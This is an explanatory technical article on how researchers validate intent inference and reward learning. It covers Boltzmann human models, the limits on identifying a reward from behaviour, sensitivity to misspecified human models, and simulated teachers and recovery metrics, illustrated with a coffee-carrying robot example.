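# Validating intent inference when the experimenter supplies the true intent

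## What intent inference is and how a study decides what the true intent was

Intent inference means estimating what a person wants based on their actions, choices, corrections or words. Engineers use it when nobody can fully specify the goal beforehand, as with a household robot, a route planner or an AI assistant. Researchers usually test such a system by comparing its estimate with an answer key, which is whatever the study treats as the true intent. The recovery score measures how closely the two match. Researchers often supply the key themselves, so the meaning of a high score depends on how they decided on the key.

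*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that carries a cup of coffee across a table cluttered with objects such as fruit, a laptop, a phone, glasses and a camera. The robot has to learn which objects its user wants it to keep the cup away from. It shows the user two possible paths, asks which is better, revises its estimate and picks another pair. If after a few questions it steers around the laptop and passes over the fruit, how would anyone know that it had learned correctly?

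Tung and colleagues checked the robot's estimates in two ways. First, they wrote ten scripted teachers, programs that answer each question using a reward function the researchers chose, and compared the robot's estimates with those functions. On the table task the correlation reached 0.979, where 1 is a perfect match. Second, they recruited 25 people on a university campus and told them that the preferred behaviour was to avoid passing over electronics. The researchers expressed this instruction as penalties of 2.0 for each point of the path above electronics, 0.1 for each point above fruit or accessories, and 1.0 per unit of path length, all rescaled before use. The median correlation was 0.97.

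Tung and colleagues suggest that the few participants whose results fell well away from the rest may not have followed the instructions. That explanation is sensible if the instructions define the true intent, but a participant who answered honestly and cared more about getting the coffee quickly than about a stranger's laptop could have produced the same low score.

### Reward functions, human models and Bayes' rule

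A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number to formally represent what a person wants. In the coffee task, it is a weighted sum. The robot counts the points on a path that lie above each kind of object, measures the path's length, multiplies each quantity by a weight and adds the results. Learning what the user wants then means learning the weights. The estimate cannot include a wish that has no term in the sum, such as keeping the arm away from the user's face.

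The robot observes choices and has to work back to weights, so it needs an assumed rule that links the two. This rule is the human model. If people always picked the best option, a single choice would rule out every reward function that ranks some other option higher. People slip, however, and most researchers use a softer rule. They assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general form, which for simple cases reads:

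P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

Here c is the option the person picked, r(c) is its reward, and the sum runs over every option c′ the person could have picked. The rationality constant β sets how strongly reward affects the choice. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and in the limit of infinite β the person always picks the best option. Suppose a user who minds about the laptop is choosing between a direct path that crosses it, with reward −2, and a detour that avoids it, with reward −1. This user takes the detour 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 5.

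Bayes' rule runs the formula backwards, from the choice to the reward:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

P(r) is the probability that the robot gives to a reward function before it sees the choice. For each candidate reward function, the robot multiplies P(r) by the probability of the observed choice under that function, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose it starts with two candidates at 50% each. In the first, the user minds about the laptop and has the rewards above. In the second, the user minds only about delay, and the two rewards are swapped. If β = 1, one choice of the detour raises the probability that the user minds about the laptop to 73%, and three such choices raise it to 95%. If β = 5, a single choice raises it above 99%.

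β controls how much the robot infers from one answer, and someone has to choose its value. If the robot assumes β = 5 and the user clicks carelessly, one slip will leave it nearly certain of the wrong intent. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) presents theory and experiments in which overestimating β is particularly harmful, and notes that earlier work often fixed β at a rule-of-thumb value. A wrong β is one case of misspecification, a mismatch between a system's model of people and how they behave.

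The formula applies to much more than questions with two pictures. Jeon, Milli and Dragan treat almost any human act as a choice from a set of options, which may never be shown to the person. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so switching it off counts as preferring that the robot stop there rather than carry on. A spoken instruction is a choice among the sentences the speaker might have used. Jeon and colleagues also warn that when the options are implicit, the researcher has to guess them, and a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

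### Three research traditions

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that earns the most reward under a given reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms and recognised that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore computed a probability for each candidate reward function instead of choosing one, and allowed for a demonstrator who makes mistakes. To test the method, they generated random decision problems with between 10 and 1,000 states, drew the rewards at random, and had two kinds of simulated agent act on them. They then measured the distance between the inferred rewards and the ones they had drawn.

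Preference learning works from comparisons, which people can give even for behaviour they could not demonstrate themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then compare pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long. The system fitted a reward function to their answers using the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options, and allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Christiano and colleagues explain that researchers can score the agent numerically if they know the reward function that generates the preferences. Otherwise they can only ask a person to judge how well the agent meets a goal stated in words, and the researchers add that "this is the situation where our approach would be practically useful".

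In an assistance game, a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person can see what that reward depends on. The shared reward encourages the person to teach the robot what they want and the robot to learn it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduce the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. The assistant in such a game still needs a model of the human. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that used one by having people build an assigned house in the video game Minecraft from a plan the assistant could not see.

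All three traditions usually assume there is one settled reward to find. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the reward by "static reward parameters" that the human observes before the game begins. Ramachandran and Amir assume a demonstrator whose way of acting stays the same over time. These are reasonable simplifications that make the mathematics work, but they exclude a person who is undecided or who changes their mind partway through.

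### Five ways to fix the answer key

The cleanest method is to choose a reward function and have a program act on it. The true intent is then known exactly, but it is unclear how closely the program behaves like a person. *B-Pref* (2021) supplies scripted teachers for preference learning that imitate human failings: some answer noisily, some give too much weight to the end of a clip, and some pick the worse option by mistake at a fixed rate. These teachers have only the failings that the researchers thought of and could put into a formula.

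A researcher can also assign a goal to a human participant, as Tung and colleagues did with the electronics, so that the data include human hesitations and misreadings. The experimenter still chooses the goal and makes it short and clear enough to fit on an instruction sheet. The assigned goal is the true intent only for participants who understood and adopted it.

When people act on their own aims, another person or a language model can read the record afterwards and write down what each person seemed to want. This third-party label describes natural behaviour, but it is itself inferred from that behaviour, so it is open to the same errors as the system it is supposed to grade.

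Asking users what they intended gives a first-party label. This is the only kind of answer key that comes from the person who had the intent, and it relies on that person knowing what they intended and reporting it accurately. How the question is asked may also affect the answer.

In the last method, a system infers preferences from one part of a record of people's behaviour, and researchers check whether those preferences predict another part. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes learning route preferences at a scale where recorded journeys can replace an experimenter's instructions. This check doesn't require anyone to write down a reward function, and bad predictions are easy to see. But a good prediction is evidence about behaviour, which can differ from intent. Someone who sets an alarm for six but turns it off and stays in bed every morning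 is easy to predict, yet a system that concluded they didn't want to get up would probably be wrong.

### Why researchers build the key themselves

Cost and convenience are much of the reason studies use scripted teachers. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, observe that user studies are expensive and hard to run, while a scripted teacher answers instantly and treats every competing method the same. They think artificial feedback should stay a core part of testing for these reasons. They also list what it leaves out, including fatigue, distraction, misunderstood tasks and disagreement between labellers.

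Experimenters commonly supply the true intent themselves. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithm on people other than the authors. Of the studies that had, only 41% included non-experts. In Muslimani and Taylor's own experiment, on a task in which a cart has to swing a pole upright, their method did about as well with human teachers as with simulated ones. This result supports simulated teachers only for tasks with an agreed goal, because everyone can see whether a pole is upright and the experiment scored both groups with the benchmark's own reward function.

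In the user study of *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants, unlike the simulated raters, often gave different ratings to stretches of behaviour that had earned similar rewards from the benchmark. These differences count as error when measured against the benchmark, but the paper's interpretation is that the participants had preferences the benchmark's reward did not contain.

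The main obstacle to validating intent inference is that nobody can observe a person's reward function, and more funding for user studies would not change that. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain the problem in *Human irrationality* with a hypothetical study. Researchers collect pairs of a behaviour and the reward function behind it from volunteers, then test whether a system can predict the reward from the behaviour. They would first have to work out those reward functions from what the volunteers did or reported. Either method requires an assumption about how people's wants show up in their acts and reports, and that assumption is the human model being tested. Researchers who got it wrong, in the paper's words, "would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences".

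In the coffee robot example, a shared assumption could hide an error in the answer key. Suppose a participant picks the detour eight times in ten. A researcher who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice writes "moderate dislike of cups over laptops" in the key. But the detour may have been the left-hand picture in those eight cases, and the participant may have been bored and kept clicking on the left. A robot built on the same Boltzmann formula would infer the same preference as the researcher, so the recovery score would be high whether or not the participant cared about laptops.

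Chan and colleagues respond by simulating people with chosen biases. They set the reward themselves, so they know what it is. They add that simulation is also more practical, because an experimenter cannot dictate which irrationalities a volunteer has, and real people have a mixture, some of it still undiscovered. Simulation avoids the circularity, but the score then measures whether an algorithm can recover the reward from behavior generated by a process the researcher wrote, not whether people work by that process.

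### Reliability and validity

Social scientists use the term "construct" for something they want to measure but cannot observe. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) contrasts constructs with a person's height, which anyone can check with a tape. Intent is a construct, so two terms from measurement theory apply to any answer key for it. Reliability is how well repeated or independent measurements agree, and validity is how well a measurement matches what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid. If its readings instead jumped by five kilos from one weighing to the next, it would be unreliable, and no single reading would be a good measure of weight.

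The owner can test the scale with a dumbbell of known weight, but nobody has an equivalent for intent, so the case for validity has to rest on indirect checks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several, following Jacobs and Wallach. A measure has content validity if it covers everything relevant. The coffee key covers three kinds of object and a path length, so it would lack content validity for a user who worries about the cat. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same construct, such as what the user says in an interview. It has predictive validity if it forecasts something related, such as whether the user later moves the laptop before calling for coffee. A high correlation with an experimenter's weights does not by itself establish any of these kinds of validity.

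Reliability is easier to examine, and it can be low. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a study of language tasks in which hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 38% of items in one task and 46% in another, while the researchers agreed among themselves on only about 60% of a small subset. One person can also answer the same question differently on different days. If a user prefers the detour on Monday and the direct path on Tuesday, the user may have made a mistake, changed their mind, or never had a settled view. With a single fixed reward function, the Boltzmann formula treats all three as noise.

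## What theory says behaviour can reveal about a reward

More data would average out the noise in people's answers, as long as their behaviour stayed steady. But even a robot that could predict exactly what its user would do in every situation could not identify the user's reward function from behaviour alone, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Nor could it work out how the user's wants lead to actions. Both limits are mathematical, so a better algorithm doesn't remove them.

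### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Theorists usually describe the person's situation as a Markov decision process. It consists of states (such as the positions of the cup), actions that lead from one state to another with fixed probabilities, a reward for each move, and a discount factor γ that shrinks a reward for every step the person waits. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 one step later counts as 9. Watching the person can reveal at most their policy, which is the probability that they take each action in each state.

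Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives their condition for rewards that depend only on the state. In every state, the action the person takes must lead to next states worth at least as much, on average, as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every state is then worth zero and no action is better than another. The condition therefore can't rule out that someone who has steered around laptops for years has no preferences at all. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This produces a single answer, but nothing in the behaviour shows that people's real rewards separate policies so sharply.

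The Boltzmann rule gets rid of the all-zero reward. Under that rule a person with nothing at stake picks at random, and a user who takes the detour 73% of the time evidently doesn't. A subtler ambiguity remains. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can change a reward function as follows without changing the best policy:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

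Here s is the state before the action a, and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy, except multiplying the reward by a positive number.

Suppose the cup can reach the user in two moves, passing over either the laptop or the fruit, and γ is 0.9. Reward A gives −1 for moving above the laptop and 0 for every other move. Now give the position above the laptop a potential of 20 and every other position 0. This produces reward B, which adds 18 (0.9 × 20) to reward A for moving above the laptop and subtracts 20 for moving on from there. The subtraction comes one step later, so it is discounted to 18 and cancels the addition. Under both rewards the laptop route totals −1 and the fruit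 route 0. Two people with these rewards would therefore behave identically, even though the one with reward B enjoys having the coffee above the laptop and the one with reward A dislikes it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), studied people who maximise reward plus a bonus for acting randomly, a close relative of the Boltzmann rule. Even if we know such a person's policy perfectly, we can assign any long-run value to each state, and each set of values gives a different reward that fits the policy. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that watching one person leaves as many unknowns as there are states. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that the ambiguity persists however rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*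 (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states to much more general spaces, and adds that the reward is also undetermined for situations the person never reaches.

Watching the same person in different circumstances can help identify their reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that a person's policies under two discount factors, or in environments that work differently enough, determine the reward up to a constant. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a reward learned from sufficiently varied environments carries over to new ones even if it is not fully known. Variety also matters when two parties respond to each other, as *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) finds that a single fixed pair of policies can leave the responding player's reward undetermined. The same limit applies to the easier goal of predicting that player's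 responses. These methods all rely on knowing how the person turns a reward into a policy.

### Splitting a policy into a reward and a way of planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer doesn't know how a person turns a reward into behaviour. They define a planner as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner includes all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. They model a person as a planner paired with a reward function, and the observer sees only the resulting policy.

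Any reward function is provably compatible with any policy, because for every reward there is a planner that returns that policy. The compatible pairs of planner and reward can be very different. Each row below is a pair that explains why the coffee user chose the detour over the other route.

| Reward for the direct path and the detour | How the person plans | What the person does | What the person wants |
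|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and −1 | Picks the higher reward | Takes the detour | The detour |
| 2 and 1 | Picks the lower reward | Takes the detour | The direct path |
| 0 and 0 | Takes the detour whatever the rewards | Takes the detour | Neither in particular |
| 0 and 1 | Picks the higher reward | Takes the detour | The detour |

The person in the second row has the negative of the first person's reward and tries to get as little of it as possible. The two minus signs cancel, so both people choose the same way. This also holds if both are noisy. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives each a 73% chance of taking the detour. A robot that starts by giving the two explanations equal probability will still do so after a thousand choices, on this table or any other, so new environments, which can resolve the ambiguity from shaping, don't resolve this one. Yet to help, the robot would have to send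 the cup around the laptop for the first person and straight across it for the second.

The fourth row comes from a general method that assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Under such a reward, nobody ever makes a mistake, so the sleeper who switches off the alarm every morning must have wanted to stay in bed.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out far-fetched ones, such as an agent that deliberately seeks the worst outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann showed this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. A program that outputs any compatible planner-reward pair needs only a short addition to output the policy, because the addition applies the planner to the reward. Another short addition turns the policy into one of the degenerate pairs, such as those in the third and fourth rows.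 The degenerate pairs are therefore nearly as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Changing the sign of both planner and reward also adds very little to the program's length, so simplicity cannot separate a reward from its opposite.

The proof assumes a programming language in which these operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that someone could design a language in which the true pair takes a single symbol, but that would build in the answer. They also assume that the observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, which makes inference easier than it would be in practice. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. Their argument is that human biases are so detailed that describing them fully would take a long explanation. For instance, irrelevant digits from a social security number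 can change what people will pay for goods, and a full account would have to include why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

In practice, nobody starts without assumptions. People often agree when they judge one another's wants, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that they must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Assuming that people usually try to get what they want is enough to dismiss the second row of the table, but it is less useful in ordinary cases. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish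 even later. The assumption can't distinguish between these explanations because the student is trying to get what they want in both.

### How much error in the human model a learner tolerates

If the planning rule has to be assumed, it will be at least slightly wrong, so we need to know how much the error affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a learner that assumes the wrong model of human choice still infers a reward with the same best policies as the true one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice does so if the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, whatever the exact probabilities. The sleeper with the alarm doesn't meet this condition, because they most often take the action that serves them worst. If the learner instead assumes perfect choice, any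 error in that assumption means the result is no longer guaranteed.

A robot that cannot carry out the best plan also needs to rank the others correctly. The Boltzmann learner can meet this stricter standard with a wrong β, but not with any other error in its model of the person. Skalse and Abate's result is compatible with the evidence that overestimating β is harmful because they assume unlimited data, in which case a wrong β only stretches or shrinks the inferred reward. Their analysis also assumes finitely many states and actions and a person whose policy doesn't change.

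None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong idea of how actions change the world. For example, suppose the user has reward A and a discount factor of 0.8, while the robot assumes 0.9. The user avoids the laptop, which fits both A and B under the robot's assumption, so the robot may infer B. At the true discount factor, B's penalty of 20 for moving on is discounted to 16 rather than 18. Crossing the laptop is then worth 18 − 1 − 16 = 1, so the best route under B is the one the user dislikes.

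*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. The paper measures error as a distance between rewards, from 0 when they rank all policies alike to a maximum of 1. However small the mistake in the discount factor, no guarantee tighter than 0.5 is possible, and two rewards that far apart have almost nothing in common. In the coffee example, a potential of 2,000 instead of 20 would cause the same error with a true discount factor of 0.899.

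They also prove that if behaviour varies smoothly with reward, as the Boltzmann rule implies, a tiny error in the observed policy can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. For example, one user might value the detour 0.01 more than the other route, and a second user 0.01 less. At β = 1, the first takes the detour 50.25% of the time and the second 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point reverses the inferred preference. The mistake would matter very little to these users, since they hardly care where the cup goes. But the distance does not depend on strength of preference, so the reversal is the largest possible error. The theorems describe the worst case over a very wide set of rewards, and typical errors may be much smaller.

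Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful, although they begin with a negative result. Their learner chooses the reward parameters that make the recorded actions most probable. They prove that in tasks with continuous actions, such as how hard to fire an engine, a tiny error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred parameters. For any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount in every state and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, yet the squared error in the parameters is more than half the largest possible. They prove this by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. They think real people are unlikely to deviate in such a tailored way, which seems right.

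They then give a condition under which the error stays bounded. The logarithm of each action's probability, viewed as a function of the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate must never make them switch. In that case:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average model error

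Model error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving this error halves the bound. The result also assumes that only one reward fits the data, so it does not address the shaping problem. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task in which the curvature condition fails.

They checked the prediction on simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about nearby rewards, and found that small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward. They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a craft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early. As the researchers moved the assumed model from near-perfect play towards the imitation,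 the estimate of the pad's position improved. This is encouraging, but the researchers could record how people behave under a known reward because they had placed the pad themselves, and a robot trying to learn an unstated wish has no such recordings.

Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems more than one reward fits the behaviour, and that two sets of parameters can be numerically close yet rank policies in opposite orders. The two groups' theorems are still compatible. If the only unknown in the coffee robot's reward function is the penalty for crossing the laptop, then reward B is not a candidate and a slightly wrong discount factor does little harm. Skalse and Abate accept that narrowing the set of candidates can remove the bad cases, provided that the set still contains the true reward. A researcher running a simulation can ensure this by drawing the true reward from the family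 that the learner searches, but nobody can ensure it for a real user, who may care about something that the family leaves out, such as the cat.

### Where the planning rule could come from

A high recovery score in simulation is useful, because an algorithm that fails when it is given the planner is unlikely to work on people. But the researcher has supplied the planner, which behaviour alone could not have revealed. Suppose a researcher programs one simulated user to maximise r and another to minimise −r. Both make the same choices, so an algorithm that assumes maximisation returns r for both. That estimate gets a perfect score for the first user and the worst possible score for the second, whose true reward is −r.

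Knowledge of human planning can come from sources other than the behaviour the robot is trying to interpret, such as psychology. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that most algorithms assume people discount the future at a constant rate and are indifferent to risk. Behavioural research favours hyperbolic discounting, which gives extra weight to immediate rewards, and often finds that people are sensitive to risk. The knowledge may not have to be exact. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality. However, published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely, and Skalse and Abate expect some misspecification to remain in all but very narrow domains. A finding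 about the average participant would also have to hold for the person the robot is helping.

Behaviour in tasks where the reward is already known can also show how a person plans. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases planned in such tasks, then used the network to infer rewards in other tasks. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network's inaccuracies outweighed the benefit of learning. The method also requires people to plan in the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption because people may have special habits for particular tasks. Even within one task, planning can change with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model human error assumed a fixed policy, and develops a way to infer the reward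 of someone who is still learning.

With real people, researchers also have to establish what the reward was in the calibration tasks. They could pay participants for points in a game and be fairly confident that the participants wanted points. But the planner learned from that game would help a coffee robot only if people pursue their own aims at home the way they pursue points, and testing this would require independent evidence of those aims. Interviews could supply some evidence, and although interpreting them also requires a model of people, its errors may differ from those in a model of how people choose routes. If interviews and choices indicated the same want in many different situations, that agreement would support the assumed planning rule in a way that a simulation cannot.

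## Tests on simulated people whose reward is known

Preference learning has relied on tests with simulated people since its early days, and papers published in 2026 still do.

### From a chosen reward to a recovery score

The researcher chooses a reward function, by hand or at random, and a planning rule. A program then acts or compares options according to both. The learner receives the resulting behaviour but not the reward. It infers a reward using its own model of human behaviour, which may not match the planning rule, and the researcher compares the inferred reward with the original.

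Suppose the simulated person values a near café at 1 and a far one at 3, but is so impatient that they go to the near one three days running. The learner considers two candidates, the true reward and its reverse (near 3, far 1), and gives each a probability of 50%. It assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 and ignores impatience:

P(near | near 1, far 3) = e¹ / (e¹ + e³) ≈ 0.12

P(near | near 3, far 1) = e³ / (e³ + e¹) ≈ 0.88

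Each visit to the near café divides the odds on the true reward by e², or about 7.4. After three visits, the odds are about 403 to 1 against the true reward, and the probability the learner assigns to it has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.0025. The learner applied Bayes' rule correctly, but its model of the human was wrong, so further visits would make it more certain of the wrong answer.

If the researcher instead generates the visits from the learner's own model, the person really is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 and picks the far café 88% of the time. In 68% of runs they go there on all three days, which raises the learner's belief in the true reward to 0.9975. The learner ends up favouring the true reward in 96% of runs. Three visits to the near café happen about once in 590 runs. This version of the test can show that the code works and that three visits are usually enough data, but it cannot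 show what happens with impatient people, because the simulation doesn't include any.

A learner that knew how impatient the first person was would do better, but its belief would stay at 50%, because that person would go to the near café under either reward.

### Scoring the result

The simplest recovery score is the correlation between the true reward r and the inferred reward r̂ across a set of options or actions:

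ρ = cov(r, r̂) / (σ(r) · σ(r̂))

Here cov is the covariance and σ the standard deviation. Correlation ignores the scale of a reward and any constant added to it. This is usually sensible, but it can hide errors in how much better one option is than another. With only two cafés, any estimate that ranks the far one higher has a correlation of 1, even if it values the near one at 2.9 and the far one at 3. Two rewards can also have a low correlation even though they produce identical behavior, as rewards A and B do for the coffee users. Across the cup's four possible moves, the correlation between A and B is −0.78.

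If the learner gives a probability to each candidate, researchers can use log loss:

log loss = −ln P(true reward | behaviour)

Lower log loss is better, and confident errors raise it the most. The café learner's log loss rises from 0.69 to 6.0 after three visits, so it would have scored much better by ignoring the data.

A third score measures what the inferred reward is good for. The researcher trains an agent on the inferred reward, then adds up what the agent earns under the true one:

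return = E[r₀ + γ · r₁ + γ² · r₂ + …]

*B-Pref* divides this by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so a score of 1 means the agent lost nothing by having to learn what the teacher wanted. An agent can get a high return from a poor estimate of the reward. If it values the near café at 2.9 and the far one at 3, it sends the person to the far one and gets the full reward of 3. But if rain reduces the reward for going to the far café by 1, that café is still better under the true reward, by 2 to 1, while the agent prefers the near one, by 2.9 to 2.

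Reward distances avoid training an agent at all. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced one called EPIC, which first removes any shaping from each reward:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ · r(s′, X, Y) − r(s, X, Y) − γ · r(Z, X, Y)]

X is a random action, and Y and Z are random states drawn from the same distribution. Adding a potential to the reward changes these terms, but the changes cancel exactly. EPIC then converts the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards to a distance, √((1 − ρ) / 2), which runs from 0 to 1. Rewards A and B are at distance 0. The paper proves that the distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward. In its experiments, the distance also predicted the returns of agents trained on learned rewards, even in environments the learner had not seen.

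EPIC deliberately ignores how the environment works. *STARC* (2023) describes a family of distances that take this into account, one of which is:

distance = ½ · ‖ c(r) / ‖c(r)‖ − c(r̂) / ‖c(r̂)‖ ‖

The function c removes whatever cannot affect the ranking of policies in that environment, and dividing by the length ‖c(r)‖ removes scale. In the paper's experiments, STARC distances tracked the worst-case loss of return much more closely than EPIC did. Skalse and Abate used a distance of this kind in their results on wrong discount factors.

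### When the learner misreads a bias

Chan and colleagues used simulation to find out how much harm a bias like the café visitor's impatience does. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines how a perfectly rational agent values a state:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)]

The agent picks the action with the highest average of immediate reward plus discounted future value. Chan and colleagues produced each bias by changing one part of the equation. Replacing the maximum with a softer rule gives Boltzmann noise. Shifting the probabilities P towards good outcomes gives optimism, and flattening or sharpening them changes how much control the person thinks they have. Other changes make the person weigh losses more heavily than gains, care mainly about the best moment of an experience, or look only a few steps ahead.

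The experiment used 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, each of which could take four values, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner was given 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the probability of each candidate exactly. Any failure therefore had to come from the simulated person's behaviour or the learner's model of that person, rather than from an approximation in the algorithm.

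When the simulated person had a systematic bias and the learner assumed Boltzmann noise, the learner could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and left each candidate at 1 in 64, which gives a log loss of 4.16. Using the wrong human model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did.

If the learner knew the bias, the result often reversed. For every bias except loss aversion, the learner did better with at least one strength of the bias than with a perfectly rational person. Optimism helped most when the learner saw 30 steps.

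A driving simulation helps to explain why. A driver who plans well ahead merges between two cars whether they care a lot or a little about speed, so an observer can't infer that preference from the manoeuvre. A driver who plans less far ahead leaves the road to overtake if they care enough about speed. Chan and colleagues compared drivers who planned 3, 5 and 7 steps ahead, with four candidate rewards. The log loss below comes from a Bayesian learner, and the other two scores come from a second algorithm that returns a single estimate. Cosine similarity is like correlation without first subtracting the averages.

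| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity to the true reward | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing uniformly among the four candidates gives a log loss of 1.386, so the Bayesian learner learned almost nothing from the driver who planned furthest ahead. The second algorithm's estimate for that driver was also poor, but the estimate still earned a normalised return of 0.856. Reporting only return would make this look like a fairly successful recovery. Which of the other two drivers was easier to learn from also depends on the score used.

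The learner could exploit these biases because the researchers told it which bias the person had. It may not need an exact description. When the person looked a fixed number of steps ahead and the learner assumed steep discounting, or the other way round, it still did better than by assuming Boltzmann noise. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. Such training would make a person's reward easier to infer, partly because the researcher had made them behave more like the model.

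### Scripted teachers with built-in errors

*B-Pref* applied a similar idea to comparisons between clips. Earlier tests mostly used a perfect teacher, which always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. *B-Pref* instead starts from the Boltzmann formula for two options. A clip's value is the sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps before the end multiplied by γᵏ. Changing one setting at a time produces the following teachers.

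| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward (β infinite, γ = 1) |
| Stochastic | Picks according to the formula with β = 1, so close calls are nearly random |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9, so a reward ten steps before the end counts for about 35% |
| Skip | Declines to answer if neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold |
| Equal | Calls the clips equally good if their totals differ by less than a threshold |
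| Mistake | Works out the oracle's answer, then reverses it 10% of the time |

The researchers ran two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both algorithms often did badly with the stochastic and mistake teachers. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, the skip and equal teachers were more useful than the oracle. Those two never give a false answer, and when the oracle has to choose between two equally bad clips, its choice may reflect a difference that hardly matters.

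Testing one error at a time makes it easy to see which one made an algorithm fail. *B-Pref* acknowledges that no single teacher may match real human behaviour, and suggests combining several errors to make more complex teachers. But a more complex teacher is not necessarily more realistic, and someone would have to compare its answers with people's to find out.

### Whether the errors resemble human ones

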